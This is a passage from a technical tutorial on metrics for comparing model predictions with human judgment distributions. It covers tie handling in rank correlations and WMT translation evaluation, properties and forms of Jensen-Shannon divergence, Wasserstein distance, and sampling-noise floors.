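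Ties were common in the WMT data. In the 2022 competition, expert translators marked the errors in each translation, and its score depended on their number and severity. Among pairs of translations of the same source text, 53% had equal human scores for English to German, 44% for English to Russian and 42% for Chinese to English. In most of these ties, neither translation had any errors. Deutsch and colleagues expect such ties to become more common as translation systems improve.

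The scorers differed even more. COMET-22, a neural network that outputs decimals, tied 1.3% of the English–German pairs. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a rating, tied 69.6%, so its rank among 18 scorers depended on the coefficient. It came first with τ-b, sixth with pairwise accuracy (after an adjustment described below) and fifteenth with an older WMT version of τ. The older version counts a pair as discordant if only the scorer ties it, so a scorer can never gain by predicting a tie.

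Pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight, even though the only pair that m₁ gets wrong decides first place. If the six numbers were counts of answers to a survey question, m₁ would predict the wrong winner, while m₂ would predict the right one but give 40% of the answers to options that nobody chose. m₁ also has the lower JSD after the counts are converted to shares (0.08 bits against 0.24), but m₂ would be more useful to a campaign that only needs to know the winner.

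The baseline also depends on the share of ties. On the English–German data, a scorer that rates every translation the same has an accuracy of 0.534, because that fraction of pairs is tied. The best real scorer reached 0.605. An accuracy of 0.6 would be poor on data with few ties but was near the top here. Deutsch and colleagues suggest also computing precision and recall separately for ties and for ordered pairs. By these measures, COMET-22 was better at finding ties than at ordering the other pairs.

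### Tie calibration

Pairwise accuracy puts a scorer that outputs decimals at a disadvantage. Such a scorer may give two flawless translations 0.912 and 0.914, which counts as an error even though the scores are nearly tied. Tie calibration, which Deutsch and colleagues introduced in the same paper, treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. It tries every difference between the scorer's outputs as ε and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

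For m₂ the possible thresholds run from 0 to 5. With ε = 1, neighbouring scores tie. This corrects three of the six invented orderings but turns two concordant pairs into false ties, so the number of correct pairs rises from 9 to 10. A threshold of 2 also gives 10, and larger thresholds give fewer. Calibration therefore raises the accuracy of m₂ to only 0.67, still far below the 0.93 of m₁, which gains nothing from calibration. Tie calibration can compensate for overly precise scores, but not for scores that fail to reflect which translations are equally good.

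The procedure chooses ε on the same data it uses for evaluation. Deutsch and colleagues defend this as a way to put all scorers on an equal footing. They also tested how well a threshold from one year works on another year's data. For BLEURT-20 on English to German, using the other year's threshold changed accuracy by about 2%. On Chinese to English, the thresholds did not carry over. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because only 23% of pairs were tied in the 2021 data, compared with 41% in 2022.

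Calibration also keeps a scorer from falling below the share of pairs tied in the reference, because a large enough ε ties all of its predictions. One scorer in the English–German comparison had a negative τ-b but still scored 0.534, the same as the constant scorer.

Ties with a threshold do not form consistent groups. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and ε = 1, the first two tie and the last two tie, but the first and third do not. A measure that counts pairs can still use these ties, but average ranks need every option to belong to one group, so tie calibration doesn't carry over directly to Spearman's ρ.

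### Weighing the size of the difference

WMT adopted pairwise accuracy with tie calibration for scoring individual translations and still used it in 2025. *TQLite* (2026), which trains small models to judge translations, uses it too. But Deutsch himself has since criticized pairwise accuracy with DiIanni in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), arguing that it discards the size of the differences. A scorer that reverses two nearly equal translations loses as much as one that prefers a terrible translation to a perfect one.

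Their alternative is Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). For every pair of translations of the same source text, let a be the difference between the human scores and b the difference between the scorer's ratings. PDP is the Pearson correlation between a and b over all such pairs from all source texts. DiIanni and Deutsch include each pair in both directions, which makes the average difference zero and reduces the correlation to

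PDP = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

For a single source text, replacing each difference by its sign (1, 0 or −1) turns this formula into τ-b. PDP keeps the sizes of the differences, so it also treats ties differently. If people tie two translations, a is zero and the pair adds nothing to the numerator, but the scorer's difference b still enlarges the denominator. The penalty is almost zero for a tiny difference and grows with its size, so no threshold is needed.

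To compare pairwise accuracy with PDP, DiIanni and Deutsch used a scorer that was given only the translation, without the source text or a reference translation. It could assess fluency but not whether the meaning was correct, so a good measure should rank it low. On English to German in the 2024 competition, pairwise accuracy ranked this scorer sixth of 26 and PDP ranked it sixteenth. In the 2023 data, a second and a third round of human ratings served as extra scorers. PDP ranked them first and second, and pairwise accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. These results favour PDP if one accepts that human raters should beat every automatic scorer.

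PDP does not reward ties any better, however. On the six translations above, it gives 0.71 to m₁ and 0.83 to m₂, the reverse of their ranking under pairwise accuracy. With only one source text, PDP equals the ordinary Pearson correlation, which the swap in m₁ lowers more than the invented differences in m₂ do. Like Pearson, PDP is also sensitive to outliers. When DiIanni and Deutsch changed a single score to an extreme value, it harmed PDP more than pairwise accuracy.

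WMT has since switched to PDP. Tencent Hunyuan's *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, calls the official 2026 measure for individual translations "screen-based" PDP. Annotators saw three translations at once, according to WMT (2026), so the term presumably means that only translations shown together form pairs. WMT also added a separate task in which programs detect error-free translations, which account for most of the ties in the 2022 data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also reports PDP, along with three forms of Pearson correlation.

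Other competitions have not followed. According to IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, the 2026 task at the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation still uses τ-b for individual translations. Researchers in one field are therefore handling ties in three different ways in the same year.

There is more agreement on how to compare whole translation systems. Both competitions use soft pairwise accuracy, which replaces the verdicts "better", "worse" and "tied" with degrees of confidence. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives one p-value, and the same test on the scorer's ratings gives another. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) defines soft pairwise accuracy as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two p-values. A scorer gets full credit for a pair if its p-value matches the human one, even if neither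 test shows a clear winner.

### When people are evenly split

In a survey, a tie between the leading options is often the main finding, but the usual versions of τ give no credit for predicting it. Suppose people divide 40%, 40% and 20% over three options, and three models make the predictions below. In the last column, shares within five percentage points of each other count as tied, in both the reference and the prediction.

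| Prediction | τ-a | τ-b | Gamma | ρ | Pairwise accuracy | Accuracy, 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 20 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 42, 38, 20 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 70, 20, 10 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

τ-a and gamma give a perfect prediction the same score as one that expects a landslide. τ-b and ρ do separate those two, but only because the landslide prediction loses points for its invented order. Neither they nor exact pairwise accuracy can tell the near miss in the second row from the landslide in the third. Only the version with a tolerance does.

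The problem is worse with two options. If people split 50–50, τ-b and ρ are undefined for every prediction, so they can't distinguish a model that predicts 50–50, with a JSD of 0, from one that predicts 90–10, with a JSD of 0.15 bits.

The tolerance has to apply to the reference too. In a survey of 1,000 people, an even split will usually show up as something like 402 against 398 answers and not as an exact tie. Tie calibration as Deutsch and colleagues define it adjusts only the predictions, which works for error counts but would miss most even splits in a large survey. An evaluator can set the tolerance before seeing the results, at the smallest difference that would matter to whoever uses the prediction. (Differences can also be too small for the sample to establish, which is a separate problem.)

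A tolerance also makes comparisons between extraction methods fairer. Stated percentages often tie and token probabilities almost never do, just as GEMBA-GPT-4 tied far more often than COMET-22. Without one, part of any gap in τ between the two extraction methods may come from the number of decimals rather than the model's predictions.

A paper that reports a τ should name the version. WMT changed its version four times between 2010 and 2022, so even results from the same competition are not comparable across all those years. It also helps to report the share of pairs tied in the reference, in the predictions and in both. With these shares, C and D, a reader can compute τ-a, τ-b, gamma and pairwise accuracy for an item. For Spearman's ρ, the paper should state that it uses average ranks.

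Evaluators should not break ties at random. The prediction of 50%, 25% and 25% for the tram line would get a ρ of 1 or 0.5 depending on a coin flip, so two people with the same data could publish different results. People could also game a measure this way. Deutsch and colleagues found that random tie-breaking raised one scorer from −0.46 to about 0.15 on the older WMT version of τ, without adding any information about the translations. It can also lower a score on τ-b. Breaking m₁'s six correct ties at random would have reduced its τ-b from 0.78 to 0.60.

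Some code breaks ties without the evaluator noticing. A program that ranks options by sorting them and numbering the positions may put tied options in the order they appear in the file. If both lists use the same file order, every pair that is tied in both becomes concordant, and the agreement looks better than it is. Floating-point errors can also break ties by making two equal shares differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Rounding the shares to a fixed number of decimals before ranking them restores those ties.

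## What Jensen-Shannon divergence sees and misses

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) does not use ranks, so it needs no rule for ties. It computes a term for each answer option from the predicted and reference shares, then adds up the terms. Each term depends on the size of the two shares as well as the gap between them, but not on the option's position on the answer scale.

### The cost of each option

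Let p be an option's share in the reference, q its share in the prediction and m the average of the two. The option adds this amount to the JSD:

½p log₂(p/m) + ½q log₂(q/m)

Rearranging gives

m × (1 − h(p/(p + q)))

where h(u) is the entropy of a two-way split into u and 1 − u. If a fair coin flip again picks the source of an answer, the chance of drawing this option is m. Given that draw, the chance that it came from the reference is p/(p + q), and 1 − h is the information, in bits, that the draw gives about its source.

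A two-way split has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so an option can never lower the JSD, and it adds nothing if p and q are equal. The terms of the KL divergence can be negative. In the tram example, "yes" contributes −0.351 bits to prediction A's KL divergence of 0.453, because the prediction overstates it. A JSD is therefore easier to break down by option:

| Option | Reference | Prediction A | Cost (bits) | Prediction B | Cost (bits) |
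|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.022 | 0.44 | 0.009 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.049 | 0.46 | 0.012 |
| Not sure | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.092 | | 0.021 |

Prediction A's largest error is 30 points, on "yes", but its 22-point error on "no" adds more than twice as much to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its 8-point error on "not sure" adds almost as much as the error on "yes", because the predicted share is only a fifth of the true share.

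### Rare answers

If a share p of people chose an option and the model gives it zero probability, a draw of that option must have come from the people's distribution. The option then adds p/2 bits to the divergence, which is its average share across the two distributions. If the model leaves out an answer that 1% of people gave, that adds about 0.005 bits.

KL divergence is infinite in that case. DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues ran into this problem in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013), where they compared the language of London criminal trials that ended in guilty and not-guilty verdicts. They use "magic word" for a term that only one of the two distributions can produce. In a small sample, a term can be missing from one side by chance, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the term can occur with either verdict.

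Evaluators can avoid the infinity by replacing zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on the number. The table shows both divergences for an answer that 1% of people gave, if the model divides the rest of its prediction in the right proportions:

| Predicted share of the 1% answer | KL divergence (bits) | JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.0031 |
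| 0.01% | 0.052 | 0.0047 |
| 0.0001% | 0.119 | 0.0050 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.0050 |

Replacing a zero with 0.0001% instead of 0.01% more than doubles the KL divergence, while the JSD barely changes.

JSD's small penalty for omitting a rare answer is a drawback if that answer is dangerous. Suppose a survey asks patients what they do after missing a dose of a medicine, and 60% take it late, 39% skip it and 1% take a double dose the next day. One model predicts 60%, 40% and 0%, and another predicts 52%, 47% and 1%. Both have a JSD of about 0.005 bits, but a pharmacist would learn only from the second that some patients double the dose. An evaluator who cares about such an answer has to check its share separately.

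JSD penalises omissions less than KL divergence does, but much more than total variation distance (TVD, ½Σ|p − q|) does relative to other errors of the same size. Omitting a 1% answer and predicting 51–49 for an even split both give a TVD of 0.01, but the omission's JSD is about 70 times that of the 51–49 prediction.

### Symmetry, the upper limit and merged options

JSD is symmetric because swapping p and q doesn't change any option's contribution. Giving 1% to an answer that is absent from the reference adds 0.005 bits, and so does giving 0% to an answer that has 1% in the reference. Symmetry also means that the score doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. Prediction A's JSD would still be 0.092 if the reference were 90%, 8% and 2% and the prediction were 60%, 30% and 10%.

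In the JSD formula, each option contributes at most its average share m, and the average shares add up to one, so JSD cannot exceed 1 bit. It reaches 1 bit only if no option has a share in both distributions, a condition that *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) also states for the general case. Once JSD reaches this limit, it cannot increase further, however absurd the prediction is.

Merging options can lower the JSD but never raise it. DeDeo and colleagues show that the original JSD equals the JSD after merging plus a non-negative term that measures how differently the two distributions divide the merged options. If the city combines "no" and "not sure", prediction B's JSD falls from 0.0212 to 0.0186, because B had the balance between those two answers wrong. Prediction A's JSD falls only from 0.0917 to 0.0913. A model can therefore look better on a survey that groups its rare answers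 as "other" than on one that lists them separately.

### Limits from total variation distance

The TVD limits the JSD to a certain range. To find that range, let x be |p − q|/(p + q), which is 0 when the shares are equal and 1 when only one distribution includes the option. Each option then contributes m × f(x) to the JSD, where f(x) = 1 − h((1 + x)/2). This function starts at 0, ends at 1 and curves upwards in between, so it never rises above the straight line x. Each option therefore contributes at most m × x = |p − q|/2, and summing over the options gives JSD ≤ TVD.

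The lower limit uses the same curve. The average shares m work as weights that add up to one, and the weighted average of x over the options is the TVD. For a function that curves upwards, the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average. Together the two limits are

1 − h((1 + TVD)/2) ≤ JSD ≤ TVD

in bits. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) proves them for a wider family of divergences and shows when each is exact. A simpler but slightly weaker lower limit is 0.72 × TVD². *DISCO* (2025), which concerns efficient model evaluation, derives limits of the same shape for the disagreement among several models' predictions.

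Predictions with the same TVD can have very different JSDs. If people split 55–45 and a model predicts 45–55, the TVD is 0.10 and the JSD is 0.007 bits, the lowest possible for that TVD. If people split 90%, 10% and 0% and a model predicts 90%, 0% and 10%, the TVD is still 0.10, but the JSD is 0.10 bits, the highest possible. The second JSD is 14 times as large because the model moved one answer's entire 10% to an answer nobody chose. Both tram predictions have JSDs near the lower end of the possible range. Prediction A has a TVD of 0.30 and a JSD of 0.092, in a possible range of 0.066 to 0.30. Prediction B has a TVD of 0.16 and a JSD of 0.021, in a possible range of 0.019 to 0.16.

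### Small errors and near-ties

For small errors, the cost of an option is approximately (p − q)²/(8m ln 2), so

JSD ≈ 0.18 × Σ(p − q)²/m

JSD grows roughly with the square of the errors. If prediction B moved halfway towards the reference, to 52%, 38% and 10%, its JSD would fall from 0.021 to 0.0055, about a quarter of its original value, while its TVD would fall by half.

The approximation also explains why ties are not a problem for JSD. A rank coefficient can jump when two shares cross, but JSD changes smoothly. If people split 51–49 and a model predicts 49–51, ρ and τ are both −1, while the JSD is only 0.0003 bits. In the previous section's example, where the reference was 40%, 40% and 20%, the near miss (42%, 38%, 20%) and the landslide (70%, 20%, 10%) both had a ρ of 0.87. Their JSDs are 0.0004 and 0.067 bits, respectively.

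The drawback of JSD is that it gives no extra weight to predicting first place correctly. If the reference split is 51–49, predictions of 53–47 and 49–51 have practically the same JSD, although only the first has the right winner.

### The square root

Many papers report the square root of the JSD, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) distance. Unlike the JSD, it is a metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. The distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The JSD between 100–0 and 0–100 is 1 bit, but the JSD from each of them to 50–50 is only 0.311 bits, which gives a sum of 0.623. The corresponding JS distances are 1 and 0.558, and the sum is 1.116.

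Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, introduced the Jensen-Shannon (JS) distance as a metric. The argument in *Reconstruction Error Bounds for Compressed Sensing under Poisson Noise* (2016) has two steps. First, the square root of each option's contribution to the JS divergence satisfies the triangle inequality. Second, the JS distance combines these square roots the way an arrow's length combines its coordinates, by squaring them, adding them up and taking the root. Since lengths obey the triangle inequality (Minkowski's inequality, in its general form), the JS distance does too.

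The triangle inequality limits how far apart two distributions can be when the distance from each to a third is known. If a model's distance from an old survey is 0.10, and the old survey's distance from a new one is 0.05, the model's distance from the new survey is at most 0.15. Adding the two JSDs would not give a guaranteed upper limit on the third.

TVD is a metric without taking a square root. *Jensen–Shannon divergence and the variation distance* notes that TVD and its rescaled versions are the only metrics among the φ-divergences, a family that also includes KL divergence and JSD.

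### Steps on an answer scale

JSD ignores the order of the options, so reordering them in the same way in both distributions doesn't change the score. This is appropriate for political parties, but it discards information if the options form a scale.

Suppose people respond to a statement on a five-point scale, and two models each move 10 points away from "strongly agree":

| Option | Reference | Model 1 | Model 2 |
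|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Disagree | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Agree | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Strongly agree | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Model 1 moves the 10 points one step, to "agree", and Model 2 moves them four steps, to "strongly disagree". Both have a TVD of 0.10 and a JSD of 0.013 bits because "agree" and "strongly disagree" have the same share in the reference.

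The Wasserstein distance does tell them apart. It is the least total of share times distance that one has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For an ordered scale with steps of equal length, it has a simple formula:

W = Σ|F − G|

Here F and G are the cumulative shares (the share at or below each option) of the reference and the prediction, and the sum runs over all options but the last. For model 1 the cumulative shares differ only at "agree", by 0.10, so W = 0.10. For model 2 they differ by 0.10 at each of the first four options, so W = 0.40. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, the mean rating is 3.75 in the reference, 3.65 for model 1 and 3.35 for model 2.

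JSD can be lower for the worse prediction. If model 1 had moved 11 points to "agree" instead of 10, its JSD would be higher than model 2's. If everyone chose "strongly agree", a model that put all its probability on "agree" and one that put it all on "strongly disagree" would both have the maximum JSD of 1 bit.

The Wasserstein distance requires assumptions that JSD does not. The evaluator has to decide how far apart the options are, and the step from "neutral" to "agree" may not be as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". An answer such as "don't know" has no natural place on the scale. The maximum distance also grows with the number of options, reaching 4 for five options spaced one unit apart, so evaluators often divide the distance by its maximum.

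### Bits, nats and square roots

A value labelled "JSD" can stand for four different numbers. The logarithm can have base 2, which gives bits, or base e, which gives nats, and the paper may or may not have taken the square root. The last two columns of the table help to identify which form a program or a paper uses:

| Form | Prediction A | Prediction B | 100–0 against 50–50 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
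| JSD, bits | 0.092 | 0.021 | 0.31 | 1 |
| JSD, nats | 0.064 | 0.015 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| JS distance, base 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 1 |
| JS distance, base e | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

A reader who mistakes prediction A's distance of 0.30 for a divergence would overestimate its divergence by more than a factor of three. Multiplying a divergence in bits by ln 2, or 0.693, converts it to nats.

Software packages also differ in whether they return the divergence or its square root, the distance. SciPy's "jensenshannon" function returns the distance and uses natural logarithms by default. For prediction A it returns 0.25, and the user has to set the base to 2 and square the result to get the divergence, 0.092. The function also rescales inputs that do not add up to one, so it gives no warning if a model's stated percentages only add up to 90. A GitHub user pointed out that the value labelled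 as the Jensen-Shannon "distance" in the R package philentropy was the divergence, and that SciPy returned its square root. ELKI, a Java data-mining library, avoids this confusion by offering two separately named functions.

Comparing 100–0 with 50–50 is an easy way to check which form a program computes, because all four forms give different values. Two distributions with no overlap are a poor test, because the divergence and the distance are both 1 in base 2.

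Papers from 2026 use several of these forms, sometimes side by side. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* gives most of its divergences in nats, one table in bits and several others as distances, and warns that distances and divergences are not directly comparable. It reports a difference of at most 0.64 bits between stated percentages and repeated single choices, and a difference of 0.50 nats between the smallest and the largest Llama model. Because 0.50 nats is 0.72 bits, the two models differed more than the two elicitation methods.

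*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the predictions of reasoning models with the labels that 100 people gave to each item. The main text calls the measure "Jensen–Shannon Divergence", but the appendix defines "JSD" as the distance, which is the square root of the divergence, and does not give the logarithm's base. On one of the three datasets, the scores run from 0.072 to 0.095. These are probably divergences, because the researchers divide each option's raw score by the sum of the raw scores, which tends to produce fairly even predictions. Between an even three-way split and a human split of 60%, 30% and 10%, the divergence is 0.05 to 0.08, depending on the base, and the distance is 0.23 to 0.28.

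In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) state that they take the square root of the JSD and specify the base of the logarithm. They gave 100 puzzles with several correct solutions to people and to three models, and compared how often each solution came up. The average JS distance between people and GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.56, and the average TVD was 0.54. A JS distance of 0.56 corresponds to a JSD of only about 0.3 bits, so it is less extreme than a divergence of 0.56 would be. By both JS distance and TVD, all three models were closer to each other than any of them was to people.

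That conversion is approximate because the square of an average distance is not the average divergence. Predictions A and B have an average JSD of 0.056 bits, but their average distance is 0.224, which squares to 0.050. An exact conversion has to square each item's distance before averaging, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* does for its comparison of summer and winter travel.

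The two averages can also rank models differently. Suppose one model has a distance of 0.30 on each of two items, and another has 0 on the first and 0.50 on the second. The second model has a lower average distance (0.25 against 0.30) but a higher average JSD (0.125 against 0.09), because squaring the distances gives more weight to its one large error.

### How many answers reveal the difference

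It is hard to judge whether a JSD of 0.092 bits is large. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, translate it into a number of answers. Suppose someone knows both distributions exactly and receives N independent answers, all from the reference or all from the prediction, with equal chances. The best test multiplies the probabilities of the answers under each distribution and picks the source with the larger product. If the JSD is d bits, the test is wrong with a probability of at most ε once

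N ≥ ln(1/ε)/(d ln 2)

For an error rate of 5%, 48 answers are enough for prediction A and 205 for prediction B. Halving the JSD doubles the number.

The proof bounds the error by e^(−NC), where C is the Chernoff information, and uses a chain of inequalities to show that C is at least d ln 2. Each step loosens the bound, so the formula gives a number of answers that is sufficient but may be more than necessary. A normal approximation puts the number needed at about 20 for prediction A and 90 for prediction B.

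Richter and colleagues also consider a panel in which each member sees one answer, guesses its source and votes. For the majority's decision, their formula 2 ln(1/ε)/d² gives 713 answers for prediction A. But the guarantee fails in this example. A member who sees a "yes" should guess the prediction, because 90% of its answers are "yes", compared with 60% of the reference's. So when the reference is the source, about 60% of the members still vote for the prediction, and a large panel almost always decides wrongly. The error rate of each vote is 60% if the answers come from the reference and 10% if they come from the prediction. The proof uses the average of these two rates for every vote, although all the answers come from a single source. The formula for the best test does not rely on this step.

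These numbers also indicate how much data an evaluation needs. With 50 answers per item, an evaluator could usually distinguish prediction A from the true distribution, but often could not distinguish prediction B from it. A sample this small also has a JSD above zero from the distribution it was drawn from, so even a perfect prediction would not score zero.

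## How much of the gap is sampling noise

Because the reference is only a sample, a perfect prediction of the population often gets a ρ or τ below 1 and a JSD above 0. The noise floor is the score such a prediction would get on average, and it depends mostly on how many people answered the item.

### The floor for Jensen-Shannon divergence

For small errors, JSD is about 0.18 × Σ(p − q)²/m, and this gives the floor directly. If n people answer, the sample share of an option with true share p has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p and adding up over all B options gives (B − 1)/n, because the shares add up to one. The floor is therefore about

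0.18 × (B − 1)/n bits

With five options, a prediction that matches the true shares exactly still has an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.007 bits from the answers of 100 people, and 0.036 bits from the answers of 20. In large samples, this average is the same for lopsided and even items because the formula for it doesn't depend on the true shares.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model Monitoring*, derive the whole distribution of the score and not only its average. If two samples of n and m answers come from the same distribution, their JSD in nats approximately follows

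(1/8)(1/n + 1/m) × χ²

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, the sum of B − 1 squared independent standard normal values. Its average is B − 1. If the prediction consists of exact percentages, the term 1/m disappears, and dividing by ln 2 gives the floor in bits.

The 1/m term matters when the evaluator samples answers from the model. With 30 simulated answers, 100 people and five options, the floor is 0.031 bits instead of 0.007, even if the model's underlying distribution is perfect. Part of the gap between sampled answers and stated percentages can therefore come from the small number of draws.

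Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the formula by simulating 10,000 pairs of samples with ten options. The average JSD was 0.0023 nats, the same as their theoretical value. They report a sample size of 500, but the formula gives 0.0045 for that size and 0.0023 for samples of 1,000. The standard deviation also fits 1,000, so the reported size is probably a mistake.

The floor exists because a sample looks less spread out than its population. According to *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026), the entropy of a sample is too low by (B − 1)/(2n) nats, to leading order. JSD subtracts half of the reference's entropy, so this bias raises JSD by (B − 1)/(4n). The entropy of the mixture is also too low, but only by (B − 1)/(8n), because half of the mixture is the exact prediction. JSD is therefore too high by the difference, (B − 1)/(8n) nats, which is the floor.

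For questions with a long list of rare answers, the floor falls more slowly than 1/n. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) show this for word frequencies in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*. This happens because the number of distinct words observed keeps growing with n.

### Three to five raters

Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend using their formula for tests only if each sample has at least 400 answers and each option has an expected count of at least 5 in both samples. Many datasets are much smaller. Most language processing benchmarks collect labels from three to five annotators per item, according to Kohli (2026) in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*.

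With so few raters, the formula can be wrong in either direction. An option's cost in the JSD depends only on its own count, so the exact floor is easy to compute by averaging over the possible counts. The table does this for the tram question and for a nearly unanimous item, with an exact prediction in both cases:

| People | Formula (bits) | True split 60–30–10 | True split 98–1–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
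| 3 | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.016 |

The formula assumes small errors, but three raters can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. On the tram question they often miss an option, which raises the floor above what the formula predicts. On the nearly unanimous item they usually all agree, so the sample is closer to the truth than the formula predicts. With 100 people, the exact floor for the tram question is within 3% of the formula's value.

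A perfect prediction of the tram poll would score 0.095 bits on average against a sample of five residents. Prediction A, which puts "yes" 30 points too high, scores 0.092 bits against the whole city.

For small samples, simulation is the simplest way to get the floor. The evaluator assumes that the prediction is exactly right, draws many samples of the actual size from it and computes the JSD between each sample and the prediction. The average of these values is the floor for that item. The share of them at least as large as the observed JSD is a p-value for the hypothesis that the prediction is right.

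A bootstrap correction instead estimates how much noise has inflated a score. DeDeo and colleagues draw new samples with replacement from the observed answers, compute the JSD each time and compare the average with the original value:

corrected JSD = 2 × observed JSD − average resampled JSD

If the observed JSD is 0.025 and the resampled values average 0.029, the resampling has added 0.004. Assuming that the original sampling added the same amount, we subtract 0.004 from the observed JSD to get a corrected value of 0.021. This correction isn't possible for KL divergence, because some resamples will lack an option and make the divergence infinite.

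DeDeo and colleagues recommend their method for samples with at least as many answers as options. It can still fail with three raters, because if all three chose the same label, every resample is identical to the original and the estimated noise is zero.

A corrected score can fall below zero. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses an unbiased estimate of another distance, the energy distance, and that estimate can also be negative. Evaluators should keep negative values when they average over items, because replacing them with zero would push the average up again.

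### The floor beside published scores

Hu and colleagues report average JSDs between 0.057 and 0.085 for eight models on SimBench, without stating the base of the logarithm. The number of people per item varies widely across its datasets. The minimum group size is 10 in both DICES, which contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and NumberGame, which tests how people generalise from a few numbers. The floors below come from applying the formula to SimBench's sample sizes, not from the benchmark's results. The three options in the first row are an assumption.

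| Items | Options | People per item | Floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES or NumberGame, smallest group | 3 | 10 | 0.036 |
| Choices13k (choices between two lotteries) | 2 | 17 on average | 0.011 |
| ChaosNLI (logical relation of two sentences) | 3 | 100 | 0.004 |
| OpinionQA (US opinion surveys) | 5 | 5,339 on average | 0.0001 |

For the smallest groups, the floor is more than half of the best model's overall score, but those datasets are a small part of the benchmark. Suppose each DICES and NumberGame item had only 10 raters, each OpinionQA item had 300 people, and each item outside the five datasets in the table had 300 people and five options. The average floor over all 13,510 test cases would still be only about 0.005 bits, roughly a tenth of 0.057. Sampling noise therefore can't explain most of the models' error on the benchmark as a whole, though it could explain much of the error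 on an individual dataset.

Lower divergences need larger samples to distinguish them from sampling noise. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports divergences on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, of 0.011 to 0.023 when models state a distribution and 0.056 to 0.090 when they give single answers. The paper calls the lower range "essentially the human distribution". If the values are in bits, a perfect prediction would still score 0.011 on average on a five-option question with about 66 respondents. With 1,000 respondents it would average 0.0007, so a score of 0.011 would be clear evidence of error in the prediction.

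The number of raters needed also depends on the measure. Kohli trained models on ChaosNLI with labels from 3 to 100 annotators per item and tested them against all 100. Ten annotators per item were enough to get 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but predicting which items people disagree on required 20 to 50. The fully trained model's KL divergence was 0.136, far above the sampling-noise floor of about 0.01 nats for three options and 100 people (four times the floor for JSD). Most of the remaining error therefore came from the model.

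### Small samples reverse ranks

Suppose a population splits 52 to 48 and a model predicts exactly that. In samples of 100 people, the less popular option comes out ahead about 31% of the time, and the two options tie another 7% of the time. With only two options, a reversal changes both ρ and τ from 1 to −1. Both coefficients are undefined for ties, and over the remaining samples the perfect prediction averages only 0.33 on each. A sample of about 1,700 people would reduce the chance of a reversal to 5%.

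The risk depends on how large the gap between two options is relative to its standard error. For options with similar shares p₁ and p₂, the standard error is about √((p₁ + p₂)/n). In the example, the gap is 4 points and the standard error is 10. Longer lists often have smaller gaps. In the earlier list of ten problems with shares from 10.9% to 9.1%, even a survey of 1,000 people would reverse more than 40% of neighbouring pairs.

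Very small samples often get the order wrong even when the gaps are wide. In the tram example, only 39% of samples of five residents had "yes", "no" and "not sure" in the right order without a tie.

For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of a set of SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The most common label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. On those items, a model that predicted the new distributions perfectly would be marked as ranking the wrong label first if the evaluator used the original five annotators' labels.

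These rates apply to items that Nie and colleagues chose for low agreement. The changed items made up 4% and 5% of the full development sets, although items with more agreement could have changed as well. Some changes may also have causes other than chance, because the new annotators had to pass a test and complete a training phase. For one item, annotators judged whether a description of a woman wearing headphones on a bench implies that she is listening to music. Three of the original five said it did, but 93 of the new 100 said it was undetermined. Five random draws from the new distribution would produce the old majority only about three times in 1,000. Such cases can still arise by chance when researchers select low-agreement items from thousands.

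### Human ceilings and simple baselines

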